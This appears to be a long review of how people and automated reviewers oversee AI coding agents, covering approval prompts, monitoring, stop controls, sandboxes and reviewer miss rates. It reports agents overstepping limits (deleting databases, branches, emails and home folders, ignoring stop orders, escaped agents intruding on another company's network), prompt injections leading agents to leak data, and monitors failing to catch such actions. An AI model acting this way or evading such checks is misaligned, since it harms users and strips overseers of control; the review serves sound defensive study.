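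Approving plans instead of single steps would also reduce the number of prompts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they notice dangerous steps. A plan may be too vague to reveal the danger. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the remote server. A plan that repeated the user's phrase would have looked harmless. Developers who rely on plan approval still need some check on deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

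### Prompts that state consequences

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt for cases where an action looks harmless by itself. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

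Their prompt repeats the user's original restriction, lists the exact action and states its combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The statement comes from a separate record of what the agent did, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own description. They tested four versions of the prompt, each with 20 people who made 12 decisions:

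| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

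Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seemed to help further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either layout.

Answering fifty of the better prompts would take about 28 minutes, compared with 14 for the conventional ones, so they suit a few important decisions better than a constant stream. Real users would also meet unsafe requests far less often than the participants did, and might stop reading the longer prompts too. The participants saw only correct statements. A confident but wrong statement might be worse than none, and the researchers call for a test of whether people would notice the error.

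*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* criticises prompts that show a command instead of its effects on files. Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt the user and are easy to check.

An organisation can also measure how well its own reviewers catch bad actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how many approvals each reviewer handles and inserting known-bad actions among the requests to see how many they catch. The resulting catch rate would reflect the organisation's own staff and tasks, so it would be more useful for its calculations than a figure from Anthropic's testers. The planted actions might also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find.

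### When a person should still approve

Even Anthropic, which stands to gain from replacing approval prompts, recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its test provides little evidence about this kind of review, because the testers were clicking through a stream of commands. A developer who approves one database migration a week can spend half an hour reading the script and asking a colleague about it. Developers also seem to want to review high-stakes changes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

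Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. Tang and colleagues would have humans decide whether to accept legal terms or disclose personal data, since these decisions involve value judgments and legal obligations. An approval also records who authorised an action. But holding that person responsible is fair only if they had the time and information to make a real decision. If they approved an unreadable command after 50 others, the record mostly helps the company shift the blame onto them.

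The best reason to ask a person is that they may have information the software lacks. When the user on the shared cluster typed "cancel my job", only they could say which job they meant. Anthropic found that when its automated reviewer missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented, which is something the user can say with authority. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted this as overreach, but most users evidently didn't mind.

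Many current approval prompts make poor use of what the user knows. They show a shell command and leave the user to work out whether it is safe, which software can often judge better. If the command would cancel a job, the prompt could instead name the job, its owner and the work that would be lost. The user is well placed to judge whether that is the job they want to cancel.

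## Monitoring agents and reviewing their work

Instead of approving each action, a person can monitor the agent, interrupt it if something looks wrong and review the result. This avoids most of the waiting, but the person gets no prompt when a decision is due. They have to notice trouble themselves, or find the fault later in work that the agent presents as finished.

### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

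Factories and airlines faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate whatever a computer can do well and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that these tasks require.

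An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when they take manual control. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people learn it by acting and seeing what happens. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

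An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to an emergency immediately can't do that.

Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks.

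The limit on attention clearly applies to people monitoring agents. Nobody could have usefully watched the Nuro engineer's agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Software developers may lose skill more slowly than plant operators, because reading code uses much of the same knowledge as writing it, while watching a dial is not much like controlling a furnace.

### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in summer 2025 and found that they rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the others mostly skimmed it. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through often failed. One developer found that the agent kept making mistakes even when given the right information, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

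They put more effort into preparation. Some listed things the agent must never delete, or kept a file of standing instructions for each project. Many drafted a plan with the agent and questioned its choices, and one wrote the crucial piece of code by hand when the agent kept misunderstanding. They also split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. The researchers suspect that so few monitored the agents because these short, simple runs left little to watch. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so skipping monitoring may be riskier than it was in 2025.

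The developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. One read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The code was hard to review because there was so much of it and they hadn't written it. Each time the agent fixed a problem, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

To cope, they used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the output for anything odd. When they didn't know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent, and one of them had shipped a feature in a language they hadn't known a month earlier. Skimming and testing can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but trusting the agent more with an unfamiliar language or library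 means checking its work least where one is least likely to notice a mistake by chance.

### Checks that can't expose the fault

These interviews don't measure how many faults people miss by taking such shortcuts. An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured this for one shortcut, relying on passing tests. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. On two others, its code failed the study's automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. On the last two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a requirement or made the code fail on an unusual input.

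Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

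In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, but often it couldn't have exposed the defect. For example, one task was to add up a member's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero and the faulty code would give the full charge.

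That last test produces evidence because correct and faulty code give different answers. If both versions would pass a test, passing it shouldn't make a reviewer any more confident that this particular fault is absent. The 71 cases ended as follows:

| What the participant did | Cases | Defect fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 | No |
| Ran only general checks, such as the supplied example | 23 | No |
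| Tested for a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 | No |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 | No |
| Recognised the defect but didn't resolve it | 4 | No |
| Tested for the right risk and recognised the defect | 26 | Yes |
| Found it by another route | 2 | Yes |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. A tool that lists untested requirements might therefore help more than a reminder to be careful. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest such a tool but didn't test one.

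Programming skill seemed to matter, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so slower reviewing may not by itself catch more defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a company that measured attention by clicks and keystrokes could easily reward the wrong reviewers.

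The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The tasks were also small and low-stakes, and some participants said they would check important work more carefully. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One said the results made them suspect a trap.

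Such suspicion may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that a single success can make reviewers relax.

### Displays of an agent's steps

A better display of what an agent did might help people find its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates websites. Its display includes a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

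In the first study, people used the existing display while running several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Many participants complained that the display was long and repetitive.

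The second study tried three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the main steps. A short text gave the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification, which was also the slowest to use.

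The tasks varied between designs, which may explain some of these differences. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which also counts against the flowchart. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website without revealing that it misread the price. Developers who judge an agent's work by its plan also risk missing such errors.

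For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record of the agent's steps. Coloured symbols showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and links led to the evidence. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
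| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch more wrong answers. People using it found errors faster and rejected fewer correct answers, but they were more confident when they were wrong. With so few participants, the difference in speed could be due to chance, and the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

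The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick and the mistake looked like an independent check. Hossain and colleagues' approval prompts, which drew on a separate record of the agent's actions, did reduce unsafe approvals. The two studies differ in many ways, but where a display gets its information probably matters at least as much as its layout.

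Involving people in the plan seems to prevent some mistakes, but users still need help to recognise the ones that remain. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan. However, people weren't correspondingly better at intervening once a problematic action was visible.

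### Do agents erode the ability to oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who can't keep up with an agent take shortcuts, and then lose skills because they practice less. Companies may then train agents on approvals from tired or inattentive people. This would reward agents for output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans, and weaken oversight further.

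Good evidence supports the first step. Developers describe taking shortcuts, and participants in experiments miss faults while feeling confident. Approval fatigue may be another sign of the same problem. But these findings are about attention, which may recover after a night's sleep, rather than a lasting loss of reviewing skill.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither group was supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone can spot a mistake. For programmers, the evidence is largely self-reported. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment felt their own coding skills were "getting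 rusty".

The experiment provides a rough test of whether delegating to agents wears down people's skills. If it did, people who delegated often might have fixed fewer silent defects, but the researchers found no such relationship. This is weak evidence against the thesis, because the study was small and better programmers may use agents more, which would hide a loss of skill. The improvement in the second half also suggests that people can get better at supervising, at least within a session and when they learn what they missed.

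That improvement is relevant to an objection Mitchell and colleagues consider, which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that evaluating a search result is much easier than keeping track of an agent's plan while the agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Adapting also depends on feedback. The participants learned about their mistakes within the session, but a developer may not discover a silent defect for months, if ever.

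The final step, in which training makes oversight worse, is an extrapolation. The authors call the feedback loop "potential" and cite evidence that people prefer AI models that flatter them and that agents sometimes conceal failures. This evidence makes the loop plausible, but they cite no case in which training on careless approvals made an agent harder to oversee. A company could also interrupt the loop by auditing approvals before using them as a sign of good work.

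A company could settle whether overseeing agents makes developers worse at overseeing them by randomly assigning some developers to do part of their work without AI for a year, then testing everyone on code with hidden defects. Until someone does this, the loss of skill is a reasonable worry but has not been established.

Some precautions require so little effort that they are worth taking anyway. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift.

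Mitchell and colleagues would also test reviewers with planted errors, as an organisation can do with approval requests. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A company could reduce this problem by revealing each planted error as soon as the reviewer decides, which would also give reviewers the quick feedback that ordinary work lacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers might use the results to judge performance.

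### Enough time to intervene

A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four requirements for effective oversight. People need to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and intervene in time.

Sometimes an agent does serious damage before anyone monitoring it has time to intervene. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and all the backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Someone who glanced at the agent once every ten minutes would have had a 1.5% chance of looking during those nine seconds (9 ÷ 600). They would then have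 had to understand the command and stop it before the deletion finished.

Bainbridge gave a sensible rule for such cases. Manual shutdown can work if the process can safely continue for several minutes while the operator diagnoses the problem. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system. A developer can also slow the damage. If the database had waited a day before erasing deleted data, the company would have had a day to notice instead of nine seconds. Backups that the agent couldn't reach would also have limited the damage.

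People also need a signal that something is wrong. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a control system that compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. The aquarium agent similarly hid a problem when it estimated a missing price and carried on. If it had put "youth price not found" at the top of its answer, many more people would probably have noticed.

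### A stop control that works

Even someone who notices in time may be unable to stop the agent. In February 2026, Willison (2026) shared a post by Summer Yue, who had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation. In the process, it lost her instruction to wait and began deleting emails in bulk.

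Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what was going on, a minute later she told it not to do it, and she then told it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. It kept going, and she had to run to her computer to halt it. Her messages could work only if the agent read and obeyed them. A stop button should cut off the agent's ability to act, whatever the model does next, and should work from wherever the user is likely to be.

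*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. It also recommends being able to slow the agent down, pause it, isolate it or shut it down completely. People may hesitate to press a button that destroys hours of work, but pausing the agent loses little work if their suspicion turns out to be wrong.

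Giving a paused agent new instructions is less reliable than stopping it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six models by adding to, revising or withdrawing part of a request while the agent was working. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new request. Until agents handle this better, users should check what an agent has already done before they let it resume, and may be better off starting the task over.

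Stopping an agent doesn't undo its actions. If it has moved half the files in a folder, the result may be worse than either the old arrangement or the intended one. The Singapore document makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. To do that, they need a record of what the agent changed and a way to change it back.

With many agents, it may not be clear what to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) warns that halting an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. A stop button for each agent is also of little use to someone who doesn't know which agent is responsible. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into the network of Hugging Face, an AI company, which stopped the intrusion in July without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

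Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm and found no sign that anyone stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. When people had a chance to stop an agentic system but didn't, they usually lacked the technical means. The 80% figure covers all kinds of AI systems, and it may overstate the problem because people are less likely to report an incident that somebody stopped before it did much harm.

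A working control also needs someone who will use it. Perez describes a man who became trapped in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. A company that relies on monitoring should therefore name the person responsible for stopping an agent and make clear that they won't get into trouble for a false alarm. It should also rehearse, for example by starting a long, harmless task, pressing stop from a phone, and timing how long the agent takes to make its last tool call.

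## Sandboxes and automated reviewers in place of human approval

A person monitoring an agent may take minutes to notice a mistake that the agent made in seconds. Software can refuse an action immediately and at any hour. A sandbox enforces fixed limits on what an agent can reach, while an automated reviewer judges each action and is sometimes wrong.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

A sandbox enforces its limits through the operating system. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, a shell command in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project's folder unless the user allows more, and can connect only to approved domains. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. If an agent runs a script that contains a hidden delete command, the script may damage the project but can't delete files elsewhere on the computer.

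File limits and network limits depend on each other. Commands in this sandbox can read most of the computer by default, so without network limits, a hijacked agent could read the user's login keys and send them to the attacker. If only the network were limited, the agent could alter system files to regain network access.

A sandbox also protects against mistakes. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files while running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said that most cases involved users who had given the agent full access, with no sandbox or automated review. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that identifies the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. A sandbox that confined changes to the project would have prevented this without any need to judge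 the model's intent.

Developers can also limit an agent's credentials. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a cloud version of Claude Code that never holds the user's real GitHub login. When the agent uploads code, a program outside the sandbox checks that the upload is going to the right branch before adding the login. This lets the agent upload code without holding a login that it could misuse elsewhere.

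Rules that let commands run outside the sandbox should also be narrow. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends allowing a specific command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, rather than every command that starts with `python`. If too many routine actions need review, it advises adjusting the sandbox first.

Sandboxes have gaps that users may not expect. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file-editing tools, which follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* adds that any network access can leak data the agent can read.

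Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine also sandboxes its file tools. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the agent stays outside and only the code it executes runs in the sandbox.

### Undoing an agent's changes

A developer can also let an agent make mistakes and then reverse them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. Other systems save a snapshot of the agent's environment and restore it if something goes wrong.

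Restoring files does not always undo everything an agent did. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that programs keep their own state in memory, so a running program may no longer match the restored files. *AgentRewind* (2026) can restore the files in an agent's workspace, but it can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services. If the workspace is a code repository, any commits the agent made also remain.

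*Planarian* (2026) goes further by capturing remote state, such as a database, along with local files. After a rollback, the agent still remembers its failed attempt, so it can try something different. But restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. An agent can have a lot of freedom over things a developer can restore, but something has to check its other actions before they happen.

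### How Codex divides 10,000 actions

In Codex's Auto-review mode, an automated reviewer takes over when an agent wants to leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
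| Reviewer refused, and the agent continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of these actions. Auto-review reduced that to 3. The sandbox matters as much as the reviewer here, because it let 93% of the actions run without review. These proportions depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox. They also don't measure safety, since some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes and some of the 7 refusals may have been unnecessary.

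The reviewer is a separate agent whose only job is to decide whether the proposed action should run. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two because the main agent is trying to finish its task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle. When the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result another way. Codex interrupts the main agent after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer also reviews the retry and may still refuse.

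### Auto mode step by step

Claude Code's auto mode can work with or without a sandbox. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation gives the order of its checks as of November 2026, and the company's engineering article from March explains the two stages of review:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require an approval prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands.
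2. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. Changes to certain protected files still need review.
3. Almost everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to a fast filter. The filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic tells it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the filter objects, the reviewer looks at the same material again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
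5. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code returns to asking the person.

In the "cancel my job" case, the command to delete a job would have reached the reviewer. Auto mode blocks such an action because it treats anything the agent chose for itself, such as which job to delete, as unauthorised until the user approves it.

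The user's permission has to be specific. Telling Claude it can force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. The reviewer also enforces restrictions such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the conversation each time, so it can lose one when Claude Code compresses a long conversation. OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait in the same way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen, because Claude Code stores the rule outside the conversation.

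Handing control back to a person works only if somebody is there. In March, Anthropic said that an unattended run would end once it reached the limit on blocks. By November, according to the documentation, Claude would instead keep working without running the blocked action. The change avoids losing a night's work over a few false blocks, but it removes a safeguard from sessions that nobody is watching.

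Auto mode needs extra checks when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so a task that the user never requested can look authorised. The reviewer checks the task before the second agent starts, its actions as it works, and its results before the first agent reads the report.

### What the reviewer sees

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the results because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions.

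Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at handling overeager actions. A reviewer that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. Including the user's messages therefore mainly prevents false blocks.

Hiding the tool results also deprives the reviewer of useful evidence. If an agent tries to delete job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether that name came from a list of the user's jobs or whether the agent made it up. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, can see tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. This gives the reviewer more evidence, but also more material that could mislead it.

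Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts. Before the agent runs a command that might discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and reports the result to the reviewer. It also checks whether a code repository is public before the agent uploads anything to it. These facts come from ordinary software, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

### How often reviewers are wrong

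In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode falsely blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and failed to block 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so they leave out any that went unnoticed.

The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but falsely blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the reasoning stage reduced false blocks to about 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

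If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six of its blocks would be false. A false block usually does little harm, because the agent finds another way. But users who review the blocked actions would see mostly harmless ones, and might get used to approving them.

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In August, Anthropic reported that the reviewer's miss rate on these attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%, mainly because Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. The improvement wasn't limited to familiar attacks. Some came from a set that Anthropic never saw, and on those the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, while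 missing about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

In a separate test, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This provides little evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, which left almost nothing for the reviewer to stop.

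OpenAI reported in April that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but it didn't give the number of cases. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily false blocks, because people readily approve requests.

The least favourable result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open what the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. Agents often made such edits when they lacked the usual command for cleaning something up. Even among the 160 actions that the reviewer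 did see, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

| Published | Reviewer | What it had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| March 2026 | Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| April 2026 | Auto mode | Unauthorised actions in response to ambiguous requests | 81.0% |
| April 2026 | Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
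| August 2026 | Auto mode, after hardening | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% |

These figures don't establish whether auto-review, at 9.7%, is better than auto mode, at 17%, because OpenAI constructed its cases, while Anthropic's are things that Claude tried to do in real work. Constructed cases may be more or less obvious than real ones. The cases that auto mode caught in the comparison with 1,053 testers, for instance, were blatantly dangerous commands.

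The reviewers also have different jobs. Auto-review judges only actions that would leave the sandbox, so its catch rate excludes harm done inside the sandbox. Auto mode may run without a sandbox. Ji and colleagues' 81.0% includes actions that bypassed the reviewer, which makes it a suitable measure of the protection a user gets but not of how well the reviewer judges the actions it checks. Auto mode's reviewer also changed models, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to Sonnet 5 by default in November. A fair comparison would give current versions of both products the same tasks and count the harm that still occurred.

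### Recognising permission

Auto mode's misses mostly come from misjudging the user's consent, so a reviewer has to check whether an action is authorised as well as whether the command is dangerous. For example, it has to allow a refund when the agent has permission to issue it and block the same refund when that permission has expired.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* with 50 scenarios, each pairing one action with four versions of the evidence about whether it was permitted. Two versions authorised the action and two didn't, so a reviewer that always blocked or always allowed would be right only half the time. Two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. A third, designed to detect harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, which suggests that a general safety filter is a poor substitute for a permission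 check.

Some reviewers that appeared cautious had failed to give an answer. When Jing and colleagues asked one small model for a detailed, structured review, it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The system blocked all of these actions, so counting blocks alone would have made the reviewer look very safe. Forcing the model to use the correct format made every decision usable, although some were still wrong. Claude Code also blocks an action when its reviewer gives no verdict. This default is sensible, but a company measuring its reviewer should count failed reviews separately from refusals.

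Adding a second reviewer isn't always an improvement either. In a larger test with 1,215 requests, the best reviewer wrongly approved only one. Requiring a second reviewer to agree removed that error but blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed. That trade is worthwhile only if one wrong approval does more harm than 171 false blocks, which might be true of large payments but not of most office work. These tests used open models and single decisions, so they don't measure the reviewers in Codex or Claude Code.

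### Judging a command by its effects

A reviewer can understand exactly what the user has permitted and still not know what a command will do. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This command follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile, so the same command could delete only the build files in one folder but delete the source code and its entire history in another.

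*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system the team designed for this problem and tested in October. Caper takes a snapshot of the container where the agent works, then runs the command there with the network disabled. It records what the command reads, changes and deletes, and any connections it attempts. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

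In one test, a user asked for a database migration, but the agent's command also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer blocked the change. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. Auto mode had allowed the original command.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 development requests that can cause harm if an agent handles them carelessly. The other contains 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damages a file. Each of these 102 tasks is paired with a harmless version that has the same request and command.

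| | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes with hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows make the fairest comparison, because they use the same product, agent model and reviewer model. They differ in how the reviewer works, and Caper did much better when the damage was hidden. The models came from companies other than Anthropic, so auto mode's rates might differ with Claude.

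Another experiment withheld the report of effects from Caper's reviewer. The reviewer then blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A reviewer can prevent harm by blocking many commands, but observing the effects let Caper's reviewer approve the harmless ones as well.

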